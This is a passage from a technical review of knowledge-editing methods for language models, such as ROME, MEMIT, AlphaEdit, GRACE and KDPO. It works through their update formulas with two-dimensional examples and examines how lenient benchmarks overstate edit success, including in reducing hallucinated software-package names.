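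The first step is to find the key. The hidden state at the end of "Space Needle" depends partly on the text before it, so ROME puts 50 short random passages in front of the name and averages the resulting keys to get k\*.

The second step, before any weights change, is to find the value. ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

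The third step is to change W by some matrix Δ so that k\* produces v\*. Let r be the gap between the value that the layer should produce and the one it produces now:

r = v\* − W k\*

Many matrices would close this gap. ROME uses the one that causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for a large sample of other keys, taken from Wikipedia text. Computing that total requires only the matrix C, the sum of k kᵀ over the sampled keys. C is usually called the covariance of the keys, although it is computed without subtracting the mean.

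The calculation treats each row d of Δ separately. It minimises d C dᵀ, the total squared change that the row causes, subject to d k\* being equal to the matching entry of r. The solution is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, and the condition fixes its size. Together, the rows give

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

This is a rank-one matrix, a column multiplied by a row. The column r sets the direction in which outputs move, and the row sets how far. The output for k\* moves by exactly r, and the output for any other key k moves by r multiplied by the row's dot product with k. Every side effect is therefore a scaled version of the intended change, in the same direction or the opposite one. For example, if another landmark's key resembles the Space Needle's, its output also moves part of the way towards Paris.

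The formula can also fail badly when its denominator is very small. Benz and colleagues used it to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL. The update was about a thousand times larger than normal, and the model became 50 times worse at predicting ordinary text, measured by perplexity. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. An edit about Germany, also a single token, did not cause this damage when the name came later in the sentence.

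ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both requires two edits.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Let W be the identity matrix, so that every key produces itself as its value, and let C be the identity too. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the edit must make it produce (0, 1).

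The gap is r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Because C is the identity, the row is just the key, (1, 0). The update is

Δ = column (−1, 1) × row (1, 0)

and adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now produces (0, 1), so the edit has worked.

Suppose another landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the row is 0.6, so the edit also shifts its output by 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (−0.6, 0.6), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which is an unintended change. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited one, so its output stays the same.

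ROME uses C, which reduces this damage for keys that are common in the sample. If the sample contained nine extra copies of (0.6, 0.8), the row would become about (1, −0.64), and the second landmark would shift by only about (−0.09, 0.09).

### Protecting a key completely

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by allowing only updates that leave the protected keys' outputs exactly as they were. It projects the update onto the null space of the protected keys, the set of directions at right angles to all of them.

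In the example, the direction at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the edited key (1, 0) onto it gives 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48). This new row has a dot product of only 0.64 with the edited key, so it must be divided by 0.64 for the edit to reach its target. The result is

Δ = column (−1, 1) × row (1, −0.75)

The edited key still produces (0, 1). For the protected key, the row gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so its output doesn't change. But the output for the key (0, 1), which the original edit left alone, shifts by −0.75 × (−1, 1) = (0.75, −0.75).

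| Update | Row | Shift for (0.6, 0.8) | Shift for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, C = identity | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.6) | none |
| ROME, (0.6, 0.8) sampled nine more times | (1, −0.64) | (−0.09, 0.09) | (0.64, −0.64) |
| Null-space projection | (1, −0.75) | none | (0.75, −0.75) |

The projection moved the damage from a protected key to an unprotected one. This damage grows as the protected key gets closer to the edited one. Protecting (0.96, 0.28) instead would require the row (1, −3.43), which would shift the output for (0, 1) more than four times as much.

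Protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) would make the edit impossible, because no direction in the plane is at right angles to both. A real layer has many more dimensions, but Fang and colleagues also protect many more keys, from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. These keys have very small components in some directions. The method treats those components as zero, which is only approximately true, so each edit slightly affects the protected facts.

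### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time, but someone updating a model may have thousands of corrections to make. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes the edits together.

The main mathematical change is that MEMIT no longer requires each key to produce exactly the right value. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new fact as a condition that the solution must meet, while MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new facts along with the disturbance to the old ones. This allows a direct solution for a whole batch:

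Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between those keys' target and current values. C₀ represents the existing keys, scaled by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them.

The result is a compromise. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the row is (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0). The edited key produces (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target, and the shift for (0.6, 0.8) is also half as large.

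MEMIT then spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had identified as important. The method first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then updates the layers in order:

- Layer 3 aims to supply a sixth of the required change.
- MEMIT runs the model again, measures how much of the change is still missing, and has layer 4 aim for a fifth of that.
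- This continues up to layer 8, which aims for everything that remains.

If every layer met its target, each would contribute a sixth of the change. The compromise formula makes it likely that a layer will fall short, in which case later layers make up the rest. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller changes to the weights were more robust. Spreading the change also fits the evidence that several layers help to recall a fact. They inserted 10,000 facts in one batch this way, far more than ROME could handle one after another.

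AlphaEdit adds its projection to this batch method. If P is the matrix that projects onto the null space and K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, its update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P protects the old knowledge in place of C₀, while K_p protects facts from earlier edits. P depends only on the old knowledge, so Fang and colleagues compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

The identity matrix I limits the size of the update, so this version also stops short of its target. In the two-dimensional example, the update would move the output only 39% of the way to the target, but 98% of the way if the key were ten times as long.

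All these formulas assume that the edited matrix's output is added directly to the hidden state, but Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output first. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) suggest this as a reason AlphaEdit failed on that model, although they reproduced its main editing scores on the three models that Fang and colleagues had used.

### Fine-tuning one layer, or training a network to edit

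The simplest alternative is to fine-tune the model on a sentence stating the new fact. To limit unwanted changes to the model, researchers often train only one feed-forward layer. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. FT-L trains the layer that ROME would edit. FT-M trains the same layer but computes the loss only on the new answer, not the prompt.

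Fine-tuning is similar to ROME. For a single token, one step of gradient descent changes W by a column multiplied by the row kᵀ, and a ROME update has the same form when C is the identity. But fine-tuning has no equivalent of C to reduce the change's effect on other facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues found that fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL without limiting the weight change altered many facts about similar subjects, while a tight limit made the edit fail on about half of all rewordings.

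MEND, a method from 2021, is meant to improve the fine-tuning gradient for a new fact. Its developers train a small separate network, called a hypernetwork, on many example edits. The hypernetwork takes the gradient, split into column and row vectors, and converts it into an update that should change the fact without affecting others. Once trained, it makes each edit quickly.

A hypernetwork must first be trained, and it may not handle facts unlike its training examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that separate facts have little in common, so such networks generalise poorly and need expensive retraining. A hypernetwork also learns its corrections on the original model, so they may fit less well as edits accumulate.

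In one test, Meng, Bau and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. After the edit with MEND, the model described Curie as working in medicine or physics depending on the wording of the prompt, and it also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. After the same edit with ROME, it still described Millikan as working in astronomy, as the unedited model had wrongly done.

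### Keeping the new facts outside the original weights

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) includes GRACE and WISE in this group. GRACE keeps a codebook that pairs hidden states from edited questions with replacement states that lead to the new answers. At a chosen layer, GRACE checks whether the model's current hidden state is close enough to one from an edited question. If it is, GRACE substitutes the paired replacement. Otherwise, the model runs as normal.

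WISE instead trains a copy of part of a feed-forward layer on the edits. A routing rule then sends each question through either the original or the copy.

GRACE leaves the original weights intact, so a question that doesn't trigger the memory gets exactly the old answer. If GRACE accepts only very close matches, a reworded question will miss the edit, but accepting distant matches will apply the new fact to unrelated questions. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) also object in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that these memories become cumbersome as edits accumulate.

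The method that takes the least compute is to put the new fact in the prompt. In one version, in-context editing (ICE), the prompt is "Imagine that" followed by the fact and then the question. This works even without access to the model's weights, and removing the sentence undoes the edit. Another version, IKE, uses a carefully designed prompt to steer the model towards the new answer.

But the model may still answer from what it learned in training instead of from the sentence, which is the knowledge conflict that Context-DPO is meant to resolve. The sentence may also change the model's answers about other facts. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, ICE produced the new answer about 73% of the time, but scored only 34% for leaving other facts alone. With thousands of edits, a system also needs to select the relevant ones, since they won't all fit in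 the prompt.

Whether this counts as editing is partly a matter of definition, and it matters little to a user who only wants the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues classify methods that look up stored facts as retrieval-augmented generation.

### Editing a fact with DPO

A preference pair can also express an edit, with the new fact as the chosen answer and the old fact as the rejected one. Rozner and colleagues' method, KDPO, trains a model on such pairs with a variation of the DPO loss. The reference model is a copy of the model from just before the edit.

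One example edit changes Lionel Messi's birthplace from Rosario, Argentina, to Milan, Italy. Ordinary DPO would raise the probability of "Milan, Italy" and lower that of "Rosario, Argentina". This would make "Argentina" less likely after "Rosario", which might weaken the model's knowledge of where Rosario is.

KDPO avoids this by building the rejected answer with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the new answer's earlier words as it predicts each next word.

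| Position | Chosen answer | Rejected answer in DPO | Rejected answer in KDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Milan | Rosario | Rosario |
| Second | Italy | Argentina, predicted after "Rosario" | Italy, predicted after "Milan" |

KDPO's two answers have the same word in the second position, after the same text, so their terms in the loss cancel. Training therefore changes only the choice between "Milan" and "Rosario". Rozner and colleagues argue that making fewer such changes preserves more of the model's other knowledge.

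The training runs in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the model generates an answer, which serves as the rejected answer for the next several training steps. Training stops when the model's answer matches the new fact, or after a set number of cycles. Comparing the answer with the new fact is useful because the DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the model switched from "Rosario" to some third city, it would fail this check, and that city would become the next rejected answer.

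In a test with a series of edits to Llama-3-8B, KDPO succeeded about as often as FT-M (88.4% compared with 87.6%). KDPO scored much higher on leaving other facts unchanged (40.4% compared with 4.5%), although 40.4% is still low.

In KDPO, a person supplies the chosen answer, so the method can add a fact the model never had, unlike preference training that ranks the model's own answers.

### Training a model to apply edits from its prompt

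Jiang and colleagues combine the two families differently. They train the model once to use whatever facts appear in its prompt, instead of training each new fact into the weights, so later edits need no further training.

Learning to Edit fine-tunes a model on about 60,000 examples. Some prompts contain a section labelled "Updated Information" followed by a question, while others ask the same question without the update. The update should change the answers to only some of the questions. For example, if it changes the city where association football originated, the model should give the new city when asked where "soccer" originated, or where the sport that AC Milan plays originated. It shouldn't change its answer about which body governs football.

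By comparing these cases, the model can learn when to apply an update and when to ignore it.

When the system is in use, a separate search model compares each question with all the stored edits and puts the three closest in the prompt. Some of these will usually be irrelevant, so Jiang and colleagues included irrelevant edits in the training data. Of the training examples with updates, half contained only the right edit, a quarter also contained one similar but irrelevant edit, and a quarter also contained two.

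This approach did much better on tests of an edit's consequences than methods that write the new fact into the weights. The trained Llama-2 model averaged 86.7% on portability, compared with about 43% for ROME and MEMIT. But the model had practised similar tasks, because many of its training examples came from separate portions of the same collections as the test questions.

Fu and colleagues make this criticism of Learning to Edit, and add that it trains the model to answer in one step even when the question requires several. Their method, CoT2Edit, trains a model to reason from the edited fact before it answers. They had a stronger language model write worked solutions to questions that take several steps, and kept only the solutions that reached the known answer. Some solutions start from a plain statement of the new fact, and others from an article from which the model must first extract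 the relevant fact.

Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions teaches the model the general format. Online reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewards correct answers in that format. This stage uses about 10,000 more questions, which language models generated and a program checked against Wikipedia. Each round's highest-scoring answers become part of the next round's training data. Fu and colleagues used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and report good results on types of edit that weren't in the training data.

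Both methods depend on finding the right edit. A question about the sport that AC Milan plays doesn't mention association football, so a similarity search might miss the relevant update. CoT2Edit retrieves only the closest match, so it could find just one edit when a question depends on two. Training also teaches the model to accept the updates as true, so an error in the stored edits would become an error in its answers.

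## Do edits correct wrong answers under realistic testing?

Papers that introduce editing methods often report success rates close to 100%. But many standard tests don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit or whether it gives the right answer afterwards when it writes freely, and someone who wants to fix a model's mistakes needs to know both.

### Questions the model could already answer

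Huang and colleagues, in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested Llama-2-7B on three common editing datasets before making any edits. The model already scored 47.4% on WikiData-recent, 37.5% on ZsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio. After ROME edits, it scored 95.9% on WikiBio, a gain of only about 35 points.

These scores may overstate what the model could answer, because editing tests often give credit for parts of an answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on ZsRE questions when given partial credit, but only 18.1% when it had to produce the exact answer unaided. Both of these starting scores are above zero, so the score after editing overstates what the edits achieved.

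Huang and colleagues built the benchmark HalluEditBench using only errors they had confirmed. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata in nine domains, such as geography, health and business, and dropped any with more than one right answer. They turned the rest into questions and kept those that each model got wrong. This gave over 12,000 errors each for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

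Llama-3-8B, for example, gave "Pierrepont Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, but the correct answer is El Cerro del Aripo. HalluEditBench tests the model in five ways after the correct answer is edited in.

| Measure | Example question | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
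| Portability | In which mountain range is the country's highest point? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital of Trinidad and Tobago? | Whatever the model said before the edit |
| Robustness | You're wrong. Is El Cerro del Aripo really the highest point? | Yes |

The generalization questions are reworded, reversed, multiple-choice, yes-or-no with the answer yes, and yes-or-no with the answer no. Portability questions take up to six steps, the last being which ocean lies near the capital of the island with the mountain. For robustness, the tester repeats the challenge up to ten times.

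Two of these measures have weaknesses. The right answer to a robustness question is always "Yes", so a model that agrees with everything would get a perfect score. Locality counts unchanged answers whether or not they were right.

### No method did well on all five

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods: ROME, MEMIT, FT-L, FT-M, GRACE, in-context editing (ICE) and LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. FT-M scored almost 100% on the three older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the confirmed errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. GRACE and ICE, which leave the original weights unchanged, had the highest efficacy.

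When the question changed, though, GRACE's generalization scores were lower than the unedited model's on all five types of question. GRACE has no effect unless its memory matches the question, so the memory must have matched some of these questions and led the model to a wrong answer. A stored edit that pushes the model towards "El Cerro del Aripo" wouldn't help with a question whose answer is "Yes" or "C".

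ICE was the only method that clearly improved generalization. It also scored slightly higher than the unedited model on portability, while the other methods mostly scored lower.

Locality was poor too. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE scored below 40%. Correcting the model's answer about the mountain with one of those methods would therefore usually change its answer to another question about the same country. Results also varied by subject. ICE's locality on Llama-3-8B was nearly 80% for places but about 50% for art.

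Robustness to repeated challenges depended mostly on the model. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but every method's edits failed quickly in Llama-2-7B. ICE and GRACE had weak robustness despite their high efficacy.

### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, also edited the model only on questions it had got wrong, but they focused mainly on how researchers mark answers. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so no edit could interfere with another.

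They then scored the same edits with the lenient test from earlier papers and a more realistic one. In the realistic test, the prompt includes a short instruction, and the model writes its own answer until it reaches a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer.

The table shows the percentage of QAEdit questions each model answered correctly after the edit, first on the lenient test and then on the realistic one. MEND doesn't work with Llama-3-8B's architecture.

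| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 / 61.1 | 100.0 / 56.2 | 100.0 / 56.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 / 58.5 | 84.5 / 55.5 | 98.7 / 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 / 55.2 | 85.0 / 56.3 | 96.7 / 64.9 |
| MEND | 94.2 / 33.3 | 90.3 / 54.4 | – |
| WISE | 99.8 / 21.6 | 97.9 / 2.4 | 91.0 / 12.1 |
| GRACE | 98.3 / 1.2 | 99.1 / 1.8 | 99.9 / 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work, is the average of the realistic scores for Llama-2-7B-chat. Excluding GRACE and WISE raises the average to 52%, which is still far below the earlier figure.

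The harder questions explain little of the gap. When Yang and colleagues changed only the testing method, average scores fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, one of the older datasets, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits.

Rewording the questions lowered ROME's realistic scores further, to between 41% and 57%. GRACE did slightly better on reworded questions (8–10%) than on the original ones (under 2%), probably because its memory often did not match the reworded question, so the original model answered and was sometimes right.

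Side effects looked much milder on QAEdit than in HalluEditBench, with ROME scoring at least 92% for locality in all three models. But Yang and colleagues drew their locality questions at random from unrelated subjects, while Huang and colleagues asked about the subject of the edit. ROME's side effects are largest for keys that resemble the edited one, so random questions will usually miss them. Even with random questions, FT-M's locality on Llama-3-8B was only 61%.

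### How the lenient test hides errors

The lenient test uses teacher forcing, the same technique that KDPO uses to build its rejected answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question and the correct answer into one input, and the model predicts every token of the answer in a single pass. This is much faster than generating an answer token by token.

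One question in QAEdit is who the photographer Grete Stern was married to, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose each name is one token and an edited model starts its answer with "Walter". If the model generates the rest of the answer itself, it will name the wrong man and get no credit. Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "Walter" wrong but then supplies "Horacio", after which the model may well predict "Coppola". It would then get half credit for an answer it would not have produced on its own.

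The lenient test also ignores anything beyond the length of the correct answer. Another question asks when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the expected answer is "April 1st". One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is false, but the test gives it full marks because it scores only the first two words.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each difference using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row below adds one change to the test in the row above. Scores are percentages.

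| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For every method except GRACE, cutting the answer short hid more errors than teacher forcing did, although teacher forcing has attracted most of the criticism. The difference was even clearer without the instruction. Removing teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score and lowered ROME's by less than two points, while letting the answer run on lowered FT-M's judged score from 100% to 20.2%. The instruction probably helped the models recognise where a short answer should end.

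Yang and colleagues say that GRACE and WISE did badly mainly because the edited models added false information after the right answer. That fits WISE, which lost 37 points in the last step, but GRACE had already lost most of its score when an instruction as simple as "Please answer the question" was added to the prompt. The extra words seem to have changed the hidden states enough that they no longer matched the ones GRACE had stored. This need for a close match may also explain why GRACE led on efficacy in HalluEditBench, where that test reuses the original question.

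Some older papers used a still weaker criterion. As Liu and colleagues point out in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, they counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. A model could pass that test and then give a third answer that was more probable than either.

The criterion can also change which method looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, made batches of 16 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. When they compared probabilities, MEMIT scored highest at 86.6%, ahead of two methods that put the new facts in the prompt (80.0% and 79.4%). When the model had to write the answer, MEMIT scored 46.2%, below the two prompt methods (50.5% and 51.1%).

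### Is the realistic test too strict?

In the QAEdit experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers under instructions to mark repeated ones as incorrect. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. That counts as a failure, even though it gives the right answer.

The realistic scores therefore understate how often an edited model states the new fact. Yang and colleagues give examples of repeated, irrelevant and false additions but don't count them, so the size of this effect is unknown. The last two rows of the table give a rough range. For ROME, 78.3% of answers began correctly, and 55.6% were still acceptable at the end. Even by the higher figure, more than a fifth of the edits failed, compared with 1.5% on the lenient test.

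Gu and colleagues object more broadly that asking a judge to compare texts of very different lengths introduces bias. Most editing targets are shorter than five tokens, but evaluation templates often let the model write up to 512. Judges are also expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. The objection about length applies less to QAEdit, where the answer could end at the first full stop.

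Their own results suggest that the bias can go in either direction. They applied three editing methods, including the newer RLEdit and UltraEdit, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported scores for the edited facts as percentages. Because these edits accumulated in one model, the scores aren't comparable with those for single edits.

| Method | Teacher forcing | Exact match, written freely | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
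| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The judge gave AlphaEdit and the unedited model higher scores than exact matching did, and gave RLEdit a lower score. But teacher forcing gave the highest score in every row, so objections to using a judge don't validate the older results.

Exact matching can also misjudge long answers. Pohl and colleagues describe an edit meant to make a model say that the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. The model wrote about his career in parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. A search for the word "Rome" counts this as a success. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common once answers passed about 30 tokens.

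Pohl and colleagues also checked 200 answers by hand. A 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human raters on 90–96% of answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 88–92% for exact matching and 63–76% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. A capable judge therefore seems at least as good as exact matching, though the sample is small and most of the answers were chosen because a match appeared late in the text.

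Their judges looked only at the model's first answer, which avoids penalising harmless repetition but could miss a serious kind of failure. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes an edited model that first gave the new fact, then took it back and answered from its old knowledge. The paper's judge, which grades answers from 0 to 5, gave this one 0. It gave 3 to an answer that got the first step of a two-step question right and then went off topic. Unlike a pass-or-fail judgement, a scale like this can separate a clumsy answer from a false one.

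Edits made with newer methods can pass a strict test. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used Yang and colleagues' procedure to test a method that fine-tunes several layers while avoiding the changes that would most affect the model's general abilities. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 80.5% of the edited questions correctly, up from 2.1% before editing. The score was 57.4% when the prompt left out the question-answering instruction. An impossible test therefore can't explain all of the older methods' low scores, although success still depends heavily on how the user asks.

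### Stopping a model from inventing software packages

In some applications, a program can check the answer against a public registry, so no judge is needed. For example, programmers often ask models which software packages to install, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented package names in three open models, one of which, DeepSeekCoder, specialises in code. They asked each model for Python packages five times per prompt and kept the prompts for which more than half of the answers included an invented name. They counted a name as real if PyPI, the main register of Python packages, listed a release from before the end of the model's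 training data.

The BOUND method differs from most knowledge editing because its prompts have no single right answer to write into the model. For example, when asked for tools to work with European weather data, Llama-3.1-8B listed the real packages cffi and iris along with the invented "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr". BOUND finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference between real and invented names, then trains small LoRA matrices there. The three loss terms raise the probability of the real names, lower that of the invented ones, and keep other predictions close to the original model's. BOUND's use of both good and bad answers is closer to preference training than to ROME.

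Each edit used 50 prompts. The results below are for several hundred other prompts per model, averaged over four separate edits. Each cell gives the percentage before and after editing.

| Model | Answers with an invented package | Share of package names invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 83.3 → 37.1 | 44.1 → 17.1 | 79.8 → 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 → 40.3 | 43.0 → 19.6 | 81.8 → 83.5 |
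| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 → 16.0 | 45.6 → 9.3 | 79.9 → 74.3 |

The last column matters because a model can avoid inventing packages by naming none. ROME reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an invented package to 15.9%, lower than with BOUND, but only 1.5% of the edited model's answers named a real package. Liu and colleagues had to adapt ROME to long task descriptions, which it wasn't designed for. MEMIT changed little in any of the models.

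BOUND needed both the good and the bad examples. In a test on 100 prompts per model, removing the term that makes invented package names less likely raised their share from 15.1% to 56.5%, higher than before any editing. Removing the term that makes real names more likely reduced the share of answers with a real package from 82.5% to 15.1%.

The benefit was smaller when the models did other tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked for installation commands, the share of invented names fell from 33.4% to 22.0% on average. It fell only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they asked for complete programs, and about a third of the programs still relied on at least one invented package. They suggest this is because packages enter a program indirectly, through the modules it imports. Since they chose prompts that often caused the problem, ordinary requests would probably produce fewer invented names both before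 and after editing.

Side effects on programming ability were small. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell by about 1.4 points for DeepSeekCoder and Qwen3-8B and rose by 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In these results, "real" means only that a package exists, so the model may still recommend one that doesn't suit the task. A developer could also catch unregistered names by looking up every package in PyPI before installing it. But the lookup would no longer help once an attacker had registered the name, whereas an edited model would be less likely to suggest it.

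## Does an edited model use the new fact or only repeat it?

An edit makes a model more likely to write certain words after a certain prompt. The edited model should also identify the new fact as true, choose it over the old answer when given both, and draw conclusions from it. Many edits that succeed on the original question fail at least one of these tests.

### "Is" and "is not"

One edit in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the edit works, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". Liu and colleagues, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added "not" to the end of the prompt. Many completions would be acceptable, but a model that had learned the new fact shouldn't write "English".

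They tested nine locate-then-edit methods with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table gives percentages for MEMIT, first with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column comes from a separate true-or-false test.

| Dataset | New answer, original prompt | New answer, negated prompt | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 / 93.4 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 64.6 / 37.3 |
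| ZsRE | 95.5 / 96.5 | 87.0 / 88.5 | 64.4 / 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 / 69.9 | 60.0 / 45.6 | 32.8 / 14.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 / 58.0 | 6.2 / 14.8 | 60.9 / 13.6 |

After edits on CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% of the time after "is not". Liu and colleagues also edited the model with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Llama then produced the target word 81.5% of the time when the prompt left out "not".

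This is partly because MEMIT's edit acts at the end of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so the changed layers produce the same output at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows. The model can take the "not" into account only when it processes later words, and by then it is using a value that MEMIT computed to produce "English".

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little carefully chosen noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both search for a small change that produces a target output, and the editing objective doesn't teach the model when not to say "English". They conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

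Their own results don't support such a broad claim. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts after MEMIT edits, and the other eight methods scored between 4% and just over 8%. The edits look worse by a looser measure. Although the model usually wrote something else after "is not", it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 80.3% of MEMIT's cases.

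A larger problem is that Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the negated prompts. Before the edit, Llama may well have completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". In that case, the edited model's mistake would come from a general weakness with negation, and the edit would only have changed the wrong answer from "French" to "English". Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 69.4% is due to editing.

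### True or false?

In the second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time.

An unfamiliar prompt probably isn't the main cause, since adding an instruction lowered MEMIT's score by only about six points in the QAEdit experiments. But the scoring makes the edits look somewhat worse than they are. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but counted as failures those it judged true before and false after.

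The test is also too easy in one respect, because the right answer is always "True". Qwen edited with EMMET, a related method, gave the new answer to 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but judged 74.1% of the new facts true. The model may just have become more inclined to say "True".

Results depend heavily on the model. Llama judged 64.6% of the CounterFact statements true after MEMIT edits and 76.5% after AlphaEdit. On Wiki-CounterFact, AlphaEdit's score did not drop when Llama had to judge the statement (65.8%) rather than produce the answer (65.4%).

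### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues, in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, gave an edited model both the old and new answers and asked it to pick one. In their example, the model writes the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but chooses the old one, "New Gods", when given both. They call this surface compliance.

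The multiple-choice test uses the same 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on which AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The AlphaEdit model picked the new answer 79.4% of the time, so AlphaEdit largely passes the test, but RLEdit and UltraEdit do not.

The last two columns show how often the model chose the new answer when the prompt also contained a passage supporting one of the answers. All figures are percentages.

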